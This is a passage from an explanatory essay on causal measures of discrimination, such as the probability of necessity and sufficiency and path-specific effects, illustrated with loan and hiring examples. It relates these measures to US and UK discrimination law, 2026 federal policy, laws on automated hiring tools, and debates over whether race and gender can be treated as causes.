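| $Y_{0,M_1}$ | man | no | loan |
| $Y_{1,M_0}$ | woman | yes | refusal |

The total PNS requires a loan in the second row, so it is zero for Alice. The direct and indirect PNS add a further condition to this one, so they are also zero. An audit based on these measures would not count Alice, although the bank refused her for being a woman and never considered her credit.

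The controlled direct PNS does detect the role of her gender. When "failed a check" is fixed at no, the bank would lend to her as a man but refuse her as a woman, so the measure is 1. When it is fixed at yes, the bank would refuse her either way, so the measure is 0.

An auditor who can run the bank's program can set "failed a check" to no. Records are less useful, because every man with bad credit has failed a check, so no man in the records matches Alice. The auditor would have to use men with good credit instead, and assume that credit affects the decision only through the check.

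According to *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024), tests that compare a person with a counterfactual version of themselves rely on the rule that if changing an attribute changes the outcome, the attribute is a cause. A common mistake is to conclude that the attribute is not a cause when changing it leaves the outcome the same. Alice's case also shows that this conclusion can be false.

### Holding some facts fixed

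Theories of actual causation are accounts of what caused a particular outcome. In the simplest one, a factor caused an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. By this test, neither gender nor credit caused Alice's refusal. Changing both would have got her the loan, but that doesn't distinguish between the two factors. Philosophers call this pattern pre-emption, where two factors could each have caused the outcome but one stopped the other from operating.

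Joseph Halpern's definition, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), lets the investigator hold some other variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. If the outcome then changes for some choice of fixed variables, the suspected cause is an actual cause, provided no smaller part of it passes the same test. Alice did not fail a check. If that fact stays fixed and only her gender changes, the bank lends to her, so her gender is an actual cause of the refusal. Her credit is not, because the bank refuses women whatever their credit and whatever else stays fixed. The calculation for gender is the same as in the controlled direct PNS when the mediator is fixed at its actual value.

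This method doesn't help in every case. Suppose another bank checks everyone's credit and refuses anyone who is a woman or fails the check. Carol is a woman who failed. Her refusal is overdetermined, meaning both reasons operated and either was enough. If she were a man and had still failed the check, the bank would also have refused her, so her gender alone is not an actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. Her gender and failed check together are the cause, and each is part of it. Under two earlier versions of the definition, each is a cause by itself.

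Carol's total, direct and indirect PNS are all zero. Her controlled direct PNS is also zero when the mediator, "failed a check", is held at its actual value, but it is 1 when the mediator is fixed at no. An auditor should therefore report the controlled direct PNS for every value of the mediator, not only each person's actual value.

The verdict on Alice also depends on something outside the bank's rules. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) discusses a bodyguard who gives someone an antidote and a second bodyguard who adds poison only because the antidote is already there. The person survives, as they would have if neither had acted. If the poison stays fixed and the antidote is removed, the person dies, so by the fixed-facts test the antidote caused the survival. This seems wrong, because the antidote only countered a threat that it had brought about.

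Yet the equations are the same as Alice's, with being a woman in place of the antidote, not having failed a check in place of the poison, and refusal in place of survival. *Graded Causation and Defaults* explains such differences in judgement by how normal the imagined scenario is compared with what actually happened. It is abnormal for the second bodyguard to add poison when there is no antidote. In Alice's case, the imagined scenario is a man with bad credit who has not failed a check, which never happens under the bank's policy. On this account, we can count her gender as the cause only if we judge the policy itself abnormal, for example because lenders ought not to refuse women outright.

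Definitions of actual causation are also still disputed. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) defines both patterns without relying on any one theory and argues that the two main definitions in Halpern's tradition violate a principle that any such theory should satisfy.

### A graded score for each feature

Urbaniak and colleagues combine fixed facts with the ideas of necessity and sufficiency in a score they call probabilistic causal impact. It requires a causal model that can simulate what would have happened to a person. To score one feature, the method repeats these steps many times:

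1. Draw values for the model's noise terms.
2. Draw a set of suspected causes that includes the feature, and a set of other variables to hold at their actual values.
3. Run the model with the suspected causes at their actual values, then again with the same noise and different values for the suspected causes.
4. For a yes/no decision, record a 1 if the first run gives the actual decision and the second run reverses it, and a 0 otherwise.

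The score is the average result, scaled by how often the feature would be among the suspected causes if the method drew them freely.

They test the score on a random version of the bank, which checks 20% of women and 90% of men and refuses everyone it doesn't check. Men who fail the check still get a loan 5% of the time, and women who pass get one 90% of the time. Women who fail never do. Bob is a man with bad credit whom the bank also refused. Given each person's other characteristics, the results are:

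| Measure | Alice's gender | Alice's credit | Bob's gender | Bob's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PN | 0.045 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.90 |
| PS | 1 | 1 | undefined | 0.955 |
| PNS | 0.045 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Impact score, nothing held fixed | 0.210 | 0.240 | 0.038 | 0.228 |
| Impact score, check result held fixed half the time | 0.263 | 0.199 | 0.019 | 0.119 |

PN and PNS rank Alice's credit above her gender, and PS doesn't distinguish between them. The impact score ranks her gender first, but only when the check result is sometimes held fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues set seven requirements for a good measure in this example. Their score meets all seven, while PNS fails two because it ranks Alice's two features in the wrong order and assigns no responsibility to Bob's gender, although being a man made a credit check likely.

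The reason for the change in ranking is visible in the separate parts of Alice's score. These are the probabilities that each change would have got her a loan:

| What changes | Check result recalculated | Check result held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gender only | 0.045 | 0.71 |
| Credit only | 0.18 | 0 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The example gives all six cells equal weight. The bottom row contributes equally to both features, so the ranking depends on the first two rows. (The published scores for Alice are two-thirds of what the paper's own definition gives, because the worked example counts the chance of drawing the feature twice. The ranking is unaffected.)

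### The price of the score

The ranking depends on weights the analyst chooses. If the analyst held the check result fixed in fewer than about 16% of draws instead of half, Alice's credit would rank above her gender. Credit would also rank above gender, at any weight, if the analyst could hold fixed only whether a check took place, because this version of the bank refuses unchecked men too. By default, Urbaniak and colleagues recommend allowing any variable except the suspected causes and the outcome to be held fixed. With uniform draws from all of these, gender still ranks first. But they acknowledge that an analyst with no prior view has no principled basis for choosing, and that a bad choice can shift the scores without any warning in the output.

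The scores are also hard to interpret as amounts. Alice's credit gets a score of 0.199 and Bob's gets only 0.119, although Bob's bad credit almost certainly decided his refusal and the bank probably never looked at Alice's. Bob's score is low because his credit acts through the check, so holding the check result fixed blocks the path that led to his refusal. None of the seven requirements compares the two applicants' credit. An auditor can't add up such scores to find how many people a bank discriminated against.

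The impact score's other drawback is that it requires a complete causal model that can simulate individual outcomes, while the PNS can sometimes be estimated or bounded from records and a causal diagram. If the model is wrong, the scores will be wrong too, and auditors can't detect the error from the scores alone.

In return, the method can handle larger models than exact calculations of actual causation, which must search through combinations of variables. In a benchmark with a one-hour limit, the exact search ran out of time at about 17 variables, while the score remained usable for several times as many. The paper also proves that, under stated conditions, its method can recover Halpern's actual causes exactly.

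A simpler remedy in Alice's case is to use more of the evidence. Urbaniak and colleagues argue that conditioning doesn't correct the PNS, but they condition only on her gender, her credit and the refusal, which leaves a 20% chance that the bank checked her. Suppose the bank's records show that it didn't. Changing her credit would then have made no difference, so PN for credit is 0. PN for gender is 0.044, so the ranking is now correct, but the figure is small because the bank would usually have refused her as a man too. The corresponding controlled direct probability, with "failed a check" fixed at no, is 0.875 for gender and 0 for credit. Calculating it requires a model of the bank or access to its program, but no weights.

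### Two paths that cancel

The effects of different paths can also cancel out for one person. Suppose a hiring screen deducts 10 points from women, adds 10 points for a professional certificate, and rejects anyone with fewer than 60 points. Dana has the certificate only because a free course was open to women. The rest of her application is worth 55 points, so she scores 55 and the screen rejects her. If she were a man, she would not have the certificate, and the screen would still give her 55 points and reject her. If she were a man with the certificate, she would score 65 and pass.

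Erin took the same course, but the rest of her application is worth 65 points. She passes, and she would also have passed as a man. Without the certificate, the deduction would have lowered her score to 55 and the screen would have rejected her.

The total PNS is zero for both women. The direct and indirect PNS add up to the total, and neither can be negative because each is a count of people, so both must be zero too. Average effects can be negative, so an average effect of zero can be the sum of +1 and −1.

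Adding mediators doesn't help, because the four path-specific measures in Kawakami and Tian's method for two mediators also add up to the total. Measures that switch on one path at a time would count Erin, and so would Yan and colleagues' direct harm measure, because the deduction alone would have caused her rejection. They would still not count Alice and Dana, who would have been rejected even without the attribute.

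Such people need not be rare. In the earlier version of the hiring example where the attribute made gaps less common, 2 in every 100 applicants were in Dana's position and 4 were in Erin's.

### What path-specific effects report

Plečko and Bareinboim define total, direct and indirect effects for a single person as differences between potential outcomes, and call these the most refined level at which discrimination can be described. Path-specific effects are averages of these differences, and like the PNS they depend on the choice of hybrid case. The table gives the direct effect first and the indirect effect second, with 1 for refusal or rejection:

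| Person | $Y_0$ | $Y_{0,M_1}$ | $Y_{1,M_0}$ | $Y_1$ | Effects using $Y_{0,M_1}$ | Effects using $Y_{1,M_0}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Carol | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Dana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Erin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |

Alice and Dana have the same four outcomes, so no measure based on those outcomes can distinguish a pre-empted credit check from two paths that cancel. For both women, the effects using $Y_{0,M_1}$ show a direct disadvantage and an indirect advantage. Alice's indirect advantage is that being a woman spared her a failed check, but this did not help her. The other hybrid shows nothing for either woman, but it does show the deduction that Erin's certificate offset. Neither hybrid detects anything in Carol's case.

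Pearl's original definitions use the comparison group as the baseline for both effects, which gives misleading results for Alice and Dana. The direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is −1, so the only visible influence of gender is favourable.

Averages can hide such effects when people's gains and losses offset each other, but they are informative about the bank's original policy. Suppose half of its applicants have good credit, regardless of gender. The bank refuses all women and half of men, so the total effect is 0.5. Computed using $Y_{0,M_1}$, the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.5. The direct effect covers all women, but the direct PNS is only 0.5 because it leaves out women with bad credit, such as Alice.

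### Counting lost loans and testing the rule

A defender of the PNS can reply that zero is the right value for Alice. Tian and Pearl define the measure as the probability that an outcome would occur with a cause and would not occur without it, and the bank would have refused Alice even if it had treated her as it treats men. Someone estimating how many loans women lost because of the policy should therefore leave her out. How courts treat a refusal with more than one sufficient cause is a separate matter.

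The reply is sound as long as no one uses the PNS to judge whether a rule discriminates. If only a fifth of the bank's applicants had good credit, the total and direct PNS would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, even though the bank would still refuse every woman. So a lender could appear less discriminatory by attracting more applicants whom it would refuse regardless of sex.

Kawakami and Tian define the controlled and natural measures side by side, and an audit can report both:

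| Measure for the original bank | Half have good credit | A fifth have good credit |
|---|---|---|
| Total PNS | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Direct PNS | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Indirect PNS | 0 | 0 |
| Controlled direct PNS, no failed check | 1 | 1 |
| Controlled direct PNS, failed check | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows give the share of applicants whose loan decision depends on gender, which is needed to estimate losses. The last two rows show how the rule treats women and men with the same check result. For applicants who have not failed a check, the decision always depends on gender, regardless of the credit of the applicant pool.

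## What discrimination law asks and how far the measure answers it

US courts decide many discrimination claims by asking what would have happened to the claimant without the protected attribute. PN gives a probability for this kind of question. But the legal question is often narrower than the one total PN addresses, and some claims don't depend on PN.

### The but-for test

In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the race discrimination claim of a white employee whom the company had dismissed and replaced with another white employee. The appeals court rejected the trial court's view that the replacement's race prevented her from making even an initial case. It held that the question was whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had remained the same".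 Carson still lost because she had too little evidence that race was the real reason for her dismissal.

In the hiring example, "everything else" includes the employment gap. For a rejected member of the protected group, the court asks whether the screen would accept her if she belonged to the comparison group but kept her actual gap status. That outcome is $Y_{0,M_1}$, so the test corresponds to direct PN. Under monotonicity, direct PN is 0.27 and total PN is 0.49. Of every 55 rejected members of the protected group, 15 are direct cases and would pass the *Carson* test. Another 12 are indirect cases, which would fail it even though the attribute also caused their rejections.

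*New Proportion Measures of Discrimination Based on Natural Direct and Indirect Effects* (Shingaki and Kuroki, 2024) links the ruling to both direct and indirect effects for a single person. The court's wording fits only the direct effect, because an indirect effect requires something else to change. The paper's measures give the direct path's share of an average disparity, so they don't show how many claimants would pass the test.

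An example in the opinion shows how evidence changes PN. An employer keeps black workers who rank in the top quarter of its staff and white workers who rank in the top half. Suppose black workers are spread evenly across the ranks. Of every 100, the employer dismisses 75, and 25 of those would have kept their jobs if they had been white, so PN for a dismissed black worker is one third. If a claimant can prove her rank, that figure no longer applies to her. Her PN is 1 if she ranks at the 60th percentile and 0 if she ranks at the 40th.

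The Seventh Circuit also repeats the Supreme Court's remark that discrimination laws protect persons, not classes. This favours counting people, as the PNS does, over measuring an average effect. An employer can't answer one woman's claim by showing that its screen favoured another.

### Rejections with more than one cause

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court applied the but-for test to Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. Under this test, a court considers whether the outcome would have been different if one thing at a time were changed. The Court noted that an event can have several but-for causes, such as a car accident that happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal. According to *The Coming Causation Revolution in Employment Discrimination Litigation*, the illegal motive therefore need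 not be the only or even the main one.

PN treats such cases the same way. For the hiring applicant with rank 70, the attribute and the gap are both but-for causes, so the company can't use the gap as a defense.

When each of two causes is enough by itself to produce an outcome, neither is a but-for cause. Carol, from the previous section, had two such causes, her gender and her failed credit check, so her PN is 0 and her gender is not a but-for cause.

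For cases like this, Congress added a second standard to Title VII in 1991. A claimant can establish a violation by proving that race, sex or another protected attribute was a "motivating factor" in the decision, even if there were others. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court can declare the practice unlawful and order the employer to stop, but can't award damages or a job.

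The two stages call for different measures. PN addresses whether the employer would have made the same decision without the attribute. None of the measures fully captures whether the attribute was a motivating factor, because that depends on what actually influenced the decision. The controlled direct PNS comes closest, because it can show that the attribute would decide the outcome if the other reason were absent. An employer using the same rule as Carol's bank could therefore be liable to her under Title VII without owing her damages, even though an audit based on total PNS would not count her.

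Alice's case raises another problem because her bank never checked the credit that would have ruled her out. The Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), where an employer discovered a lawful ground for dismissal only after firing an employee. The Court held that the discovery could limit the remedy but did not excuse age discrimination.

The Supreme Court requires but-for causation, rather than the motivating-factor standard, for age discrimination claims and for retaliation claims under Title VII. The National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock* describes a 2020 ruling that extends this requirement to claims under an 1866 law against race discrimination in contracts and keeps the burden of proof on the claimant throughout the case. The same screen can therefore be unlawful under one statute and not another, depending on how many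 of its rejections are overdetermined.

### What "more likely than not" can do with a probability

In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true. Taken literally, this standard requires PN to exceed one half. In the hiring example, PN is 0.49 if monotonicity holds, which is just short of the threshold. Without monotonicity, PN could be anywhere between 0.49 and 1.

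With such a range, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. A claimant who bears it loses, because the data don't rule out a PN of 0.49. An employer who has to prove that it would have made the same decision also loses, because the data don't rule out a PN of 1. Under monotonicity, PN takes its lowest possible value and the employer would narrowly succeed. An employer might therefore want to argue that its screen never favours the protected group.

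The method used for the earlier bounds also gives a range for the *Carson* question. Changing only the group would turn a rejection into an acceptance for 20% to 40% of members of the protected group with gaps, and for 10% to 30% of those without. Since half of the group has gaps, between 15 and 35 of every 55 rejected applicants would pass the test, a probability between 0.27 and 0.64. This calculation still assumes that no hidden factor affects both gaps and decisions.

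Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With records of 500 applicants per group, the 95% interval for PN under monotonicity runs from about 0.40 to 0.57, which includes the threshold.

If few people succeed in either group, PN is small however clear the discrimination is. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman et al., 2025) describes a well-known experiment in which researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names (about 9.7% against 6.5%). Most applications with Black-sounding names would have failed under any name. Even without assuming monotonicity, the probability that a given rejection was due to the name was between 3% and 10%. The experiment is strong evidence of discrimination, but no rejected applicant could win a case on these figures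 alone.

If a court can order the company to rerun its program, it can replace the group probability with more specific ones. For the 55 rejected members of the protected group, assuming that the attribute never prevents a gap and that gaps are independent of the rest of the application, the results are:

| Result of the reruns | Applicants | PN |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted when only the recorded group changes | 15 | 1 |
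| Accepted only if the gap is also removed | 20 | 0.6 |
| Rejected either way | 20 | 0 |

The *Carson* question now has a definite answer for each applicant, yes for the first 15 and no for the other 40. Applying the threshold of one half to total PN instead gives odd results. With the group figure of 0.49, all 55 applicants would lose, although the attribute caused 27 of the rejections. With the figures from the reruns, 35 would win, including 8 whose rejections the attribute did not cause.

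Those 8 are among the 20 applicants in the middle row. Their figure of 0.6 comes from the share of the protected group's gaps that the attribute caused, not from evidence about any of them individually. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen discussed this kind of evidence in 1977, using the example of a rodeo where 499 of 1,000 spectators paid. Each spectator is slightly more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, yet it seems wrong for the organiser to win a lawsuit against any one of them on that basis. For the applicants in the middle row, evidence about why each had a gap would be better. A gap after a factory-wide layoff probably had nothing to do with gender, while a gap after childbirth probably did.

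Group statistics can also help to prove a general practice of discrimination. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that once claimants prove such a practice, the employer must show that it had lawful reasons for rejecting each affected applicant. The hiring company could meet that burden for 40 of the 55 by rerunning their files with only the recorded group changed.

Another option is to pay in proportion to the probability. The Seventh Circuit suggested this in *Doll v. Brown* (1996), where several people had competed for a promotion. If each of the 55 applicants received 49% of the value of the lost opportunity, the company would pay for about 27 rejections, which is the number the attribute caused. A group probability is enough for this calculation, although most of the money might go to people who would have been rejected anyway.

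### Paths and legal categories

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which an employer treats someone worse because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a group without adequate justification. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) associates disparate treatment with direct effects and disparate impact with indirect ones. On this view, the direct PN of 0.27 corresponds to disparate treatment and the indirect PN of 0.22 to disparate impact.

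Employers can defend a rule with a disparate impact by showing business necessity, meaning that the rule is related to the job and the business needs it. Plečko and Bareinboim represent this defence by marking paths as allowed or forbidden. Earlier work on fairness required the attribute's effect along forbidden paths to be zero but did not limit its effect along allowed paths. Plečko and Bareinboim also require the attribute's effect on the prediction along an allowed path to equal its effect on the real outcome along that path.

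Suppose the company defends its use of gaps by saying that they predict poor performance. The attribute makes gaps 30 percentage points more common. If a gap raises the probability of poor performance by 10 points, the attribute's effect on poor performance through gaps is $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$. Its effect on rejection through gaps is 0.12, four times as large, so the screen penalises gaps more than their relevance to the job would justify. Matching the two effects is a proposed standard of fairness, and courts don't require it.

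Even if the employer proves business necessity, a claimant can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. The PNS is useful for comparing alternatives. For example, if the screen added half as many ranks to the cut-off for applicants with gaps, the indirect PNS would fall from 0.12 to 0.06.

Paths fail to match legal categories in several ways, most clearly when a company deliberately uses a proxy. Suppose two companies both ignore gender and apply the comparison group's cut-offs to everyone. One penalises gaps because it believes they predict poor work, and the other because it knows this will exclude women. Both have a direct PNS of zero and an indirect PNS of 0.12, but the second company is intentionally discriminating, which is disparate treatment. The companies differ in their reasons, which no causal model of the applicants contains. The Supreme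 Court drew a similar distinction in *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), about a 62-year-old man dismissed shortly before his pension vested. The Court held that years of service are not the same as age, but said that an employer might still be liable if it used pension status as a proxy for age.

A path through a mediator can also count as direct discrimination, even without a bad motive. In the British case *James v. Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council gave free swimming pool entry to people who had reached state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. In a causal graph, the path runs from sex through pension status to the price. Changing his sex while holding his pension status fixed would not change the price, so direct PN is 0. The House of Lords asked whether he would have received the same treatment as his wife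 but for his sex, and found direct discrimination. Its test corresponds to total PN, which is 1.

Disparate-impact law also applies to disparities that the attribute did not cause. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma, which black applicants in North Carolina were less likely than white applicants to have. The workers did not have to prove that race had caused anyone's lack of a diploma. If a common cause explains such a difference, the indirect PNS is zero, but the claim can still succeed. Plečko and Bareinboim's framework allows for this by including spurious effects among those that business necessity may or may not cover.

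The causal question in a disparate-impact case is what effect the employer's rule had. If the hiring screen ignored gaps, it would reject 30% of the protected group and 20% of the comparison group. The difference in rejection rates would fall from 27 points to 10, so the gap rule accounts for 17 points. The indirect PNS is only 0.12 because it leaves out applicants who are rejected only when both paths operate. It also leaves out applicants who would have a gap in either group but whom the screen penalises more heavily for it in the protected group. An expert who reported the indirect PNS as the impact of the gap rule would therefore understate that impact.

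### US federal policy in 2026

The federal government largely stopped using disparate-impact law in 2025 and 2026. In June 2026, the Justice Department published an opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC's) guidelines on disparate impact under Title VII are unconstitutional. The department objected that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent.

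*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes three limits that the DOJ opinion would place on disparate impact claims. A rule would satisfy business necessity if it were rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. Claimants would have to meet a "robust causality requirement" by showing that the rule itself, and not external factors or other practices, caused the disparity. They would also have to identify a less harmful alternative that works equally well.

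The causality requirement concerns the effect of a rule, like the 17 points above, so it leaves less room for causal measures than its name suggests. It is unclear whether those 17 points would count, because the company could call the protected group's higher rate of gaps an external factor. The opinion would also limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and even a large indirect PNS doesn't show intent.

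The opinion is not law. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that it neither amends Title VII nor binds courts, and the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private claims and claims under state law remain available. But federal agencies have followed the same policy:

- The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
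- The Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports.
- By October, the EEOC had sent a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.
- The EEOC has also voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records, a typical mediator between race and hiring decisions.

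This makes the decision to audit a legal question for employers. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates decisions about whether to keep testing hiring tools for unintentional bias. The change affects a direct PNS less than an indirect one, because disparate treatment remains unlawful both under federal policy and in the courts.

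### What the laws on automated decisions require

Three prominent laws on automated decisions cover hiring software, and none requires a causal measure of discrimination:

| Law | What it requires on bias | When it applies to hiring |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | selection rates and impact ratios | since July 2023 |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | no bias measure | from 1 January 2027 |
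| EU AI Act | checks for bias, with measures the provider chooses | from 2 December 2027 |

New York City law requires employers to have an automated hiring tool independently audited within the year before they use it, and to publish a summary of the audit. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which the city's 2023 rules define as a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. They do this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For tools that produce scores, they replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, although many employers compare theirs with 0.8, the "four-fifths" benchmark in federal guidelines from 1978.

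The hiring screen accepts 45% of the protected group and 72% of the comparison group, so its impact ratio is 0.625. Like any comparison of rates, the ratio doesn't show how the difference arose. It is also a poor guide to PN. The résumé experiment had a similar impact ratio, about 0.67, but its PN was at most 0.10.

The EU AI Act classes software for recruiting and selecting job applicants as high-risk. Providers must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and must document the measures they use for potentially discriminatory impacts. The Act doesn't specify the measures, so a provider could report a path-specific PNS or an impact ratio. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Discrimination claims fall under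 separate EU equality laws. Under those laws, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none, so a wide range for PN would tend to hurt the employer.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have imposed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it before it took effect with a law that drops the duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Under the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a company must tell people that it uses an automated system for important decisions. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the system's role in plain language. People can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

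The rules that implement the law may require more detail. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) would make companies disclose the principal reasons for an adverse decision. If the screen rejected an applicant because of a gap, the company would have to disclose the gap but not whether her gender had caused it, so the notice wouldn't reveal an indirect case. The rules were still in draft in late October, when Crenshaw (2026) wrote to the state on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, and asked it to give businesses at least another twelve months to comply. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

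Colorado's law contains one causal condition. It covers a system only if the system's output affects a decision's outcome and is more than a minor factor in it. This condition concerns the influence of the software, not of gender or race. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* proposes a related test for liability, based on whether the decision would have been different if the company had not used the algorithm. The paper's measure compares the attribute's total effect on the program's decisions with its total effect on earlier human decisions. If human recruiters had produced an effect of 0.35, the hiring screen's 0.27 would be an improvement. But the screen would still reject 27 in every 100 applicants because of the attribute, some of whom the recruiters might have hired.

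Anyone suing over such a rejection in Colorado must use existing discrimination law, because the new law creates no private right to sue. If a court finds discrimination, it divides the fault between the software's developer and the company that used it. The new law may also help claimants obtain evidence, because companies must keep compliance records for at least three years. These can include the version number of the system that made the decision, which an expert would need to rerun a claimant's application.

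## Whether race and gender can be treated as causes acting along paths

The PNS assumes that the same applicant could have had a different race or gender. Dividing it into paths also assumes that race or gender causes things like employment gaps. Some philosophers and legal scholars argue that both assumptions misrepresent what race and gender are.

### The constructivist objection

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, defend a constructivist view of sex and race. They say social practices and shared beliefs constitute these categories, much as one oxygen atom and two hydrogen atoms constitute a water molecule. A cause, by contrast, exists separately from its effect and comes before it, as throwing a rock comes before the window breaks.

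Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion as one example. Suppose a causal diagram has arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility, and from these to some decision. To find the direct effect of being Catholic, an analyst would hold the attendance and the belief fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individual Catholics can skip Mass or doubt the Pope, but the Pope's role is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. The diagram, however, implies that all Catholics could start attending a synagogue on Saturdays without changing what "Catholic" means or its other effects.

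Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram stands for a separate mechanism that could change without altering the others. Calculating direct and indirect effects depends on this assumption because it involves changing one path and leaving the other alone. In the Berkeley admissions case, the usual diagram treats choice of department as an effect of sex. They argue that if women and men applied to mathematics equally often, being a woman would mean something different. We would then have no reason to expect sex to affect admissions as it does now.

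They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it isn't wrong in the way sex discrimination is. It would be if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as unsuited to it. On this view, rejecting someone for their sex is discriminatory because of the facts that a diagram shows as effects of sex, and an analyst who isolates the direct effect removes those facts.

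The objection applies to the total PNS as well as to its division among paths. If race consists partly of neighbourhood, schooling and treatment by others, then "the same applicant with only race changed" describes no one. In *Social Dependence*, Bernstein examines everyday claims about what someone's life would have been like as a member of another social group. She suggests that many of these claims start from something impossible, but that some are still substantively true. Even if some are true, an auditor still has to specify the application that the person would have submitted.

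### How the answer depends on what counts as gender

Suppose the protected group in the hiring example is women. Of every 100 applicants, 30 would have a gap only as women, 20 of them because of childcare and 10 for other reasons. One modeller treats all these gaps as effects of gender. Another thinks that the expectation to look after children is part of what being a woman means in this labour market, and so counts the childcare gaps as part of gender. A third counts all 30 gaps this way. For population A, they get these results:

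| What the modeller counts as part of gender | Direct PNS | Indirect PNS |
|---|---|---|
| No gaps | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Gaps due to childcare | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| All gaps that only women would have | 0.27 | 0 |

The direct share of the total rises from 56% to 85% and then to 100%, although the applicants and the screen's decisions are the same in every row. The same choice arises in published audits. *PopResume* treats first names as proxies on an indirect path, but a modeller who sees a name as simply the way a résumé conveys gender would call the same effect direct. In the online magazine Phenomenal World (2020), Hu calls the distinction between direct and indirect effects of race "inherently ambiguous" unless the researcher also says what race and racial discrimination are.

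Where we draw the boundary of a category such as sex can decide a legal case. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger discusses a man whose employer fires him for being married to a man (*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, 2021). A woman married to a man would have kept the job, so his sex seems to have made the difference. But if we compare him with a woman married to a woman, whom the employer would also have fired, his sex seems irrelevant. Choosing between these comparisons requires deciding whether sexual orientation falls within the category of sex. The US Supreme Court used the first comparison in *Bostock*.

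Even after deciding what counts as part of race, a modeller needs values for everything else. In Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), Hu describes Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school, and asks who his white counterpart is. The counterpart could attend the same school and have the same 3.7, or a 3.9 to allow for the average difference between Black and white students there. He could also attend a mostly white school nearby and have a 3.82, to allow for the national difference. Hu argues that causal facts can't settle the choice, because all of these differences are real.

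A defender of structural causal models can answer that Jamal's counterpart has whatever grade the model's equation gives when race changes and Jamal's own noise terms stay the same. But estimating that equation still requires choosing a population and covariates. In the hiring example, this choice affects only the indirect part of the PNS. Suppose 20% of the men who apply to the company have gaps, compared with 35% of all men in the occupation. Using 35% instead of 20% raises the rejection rate without the attribute from 0.28 to 0.34 and, under monotonicity, lowers the indirect PNS from 0.12 to 0.06. The direct PNS stays at 0.15 because Kawakami and Tian's hybrid case uses the gaps that applicants have as women.

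### Changing the signal instead of the person

One reply is to change only the decision-maker's perception of a person's race, not the race itself. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) describes this as the predominant view in research on causal inference. This approach fits the résumé experiments, which vary only the applicant's name.

But perceived race can't replace race throughout a causal model. As Weinberger points out, the current employer's perception of an applicant did not affect how she got her qualifications. If the model contains only perceived race, no arrow leads from it to qualifications, the mediator, so the indirect PNS for race is undefined, not zero.

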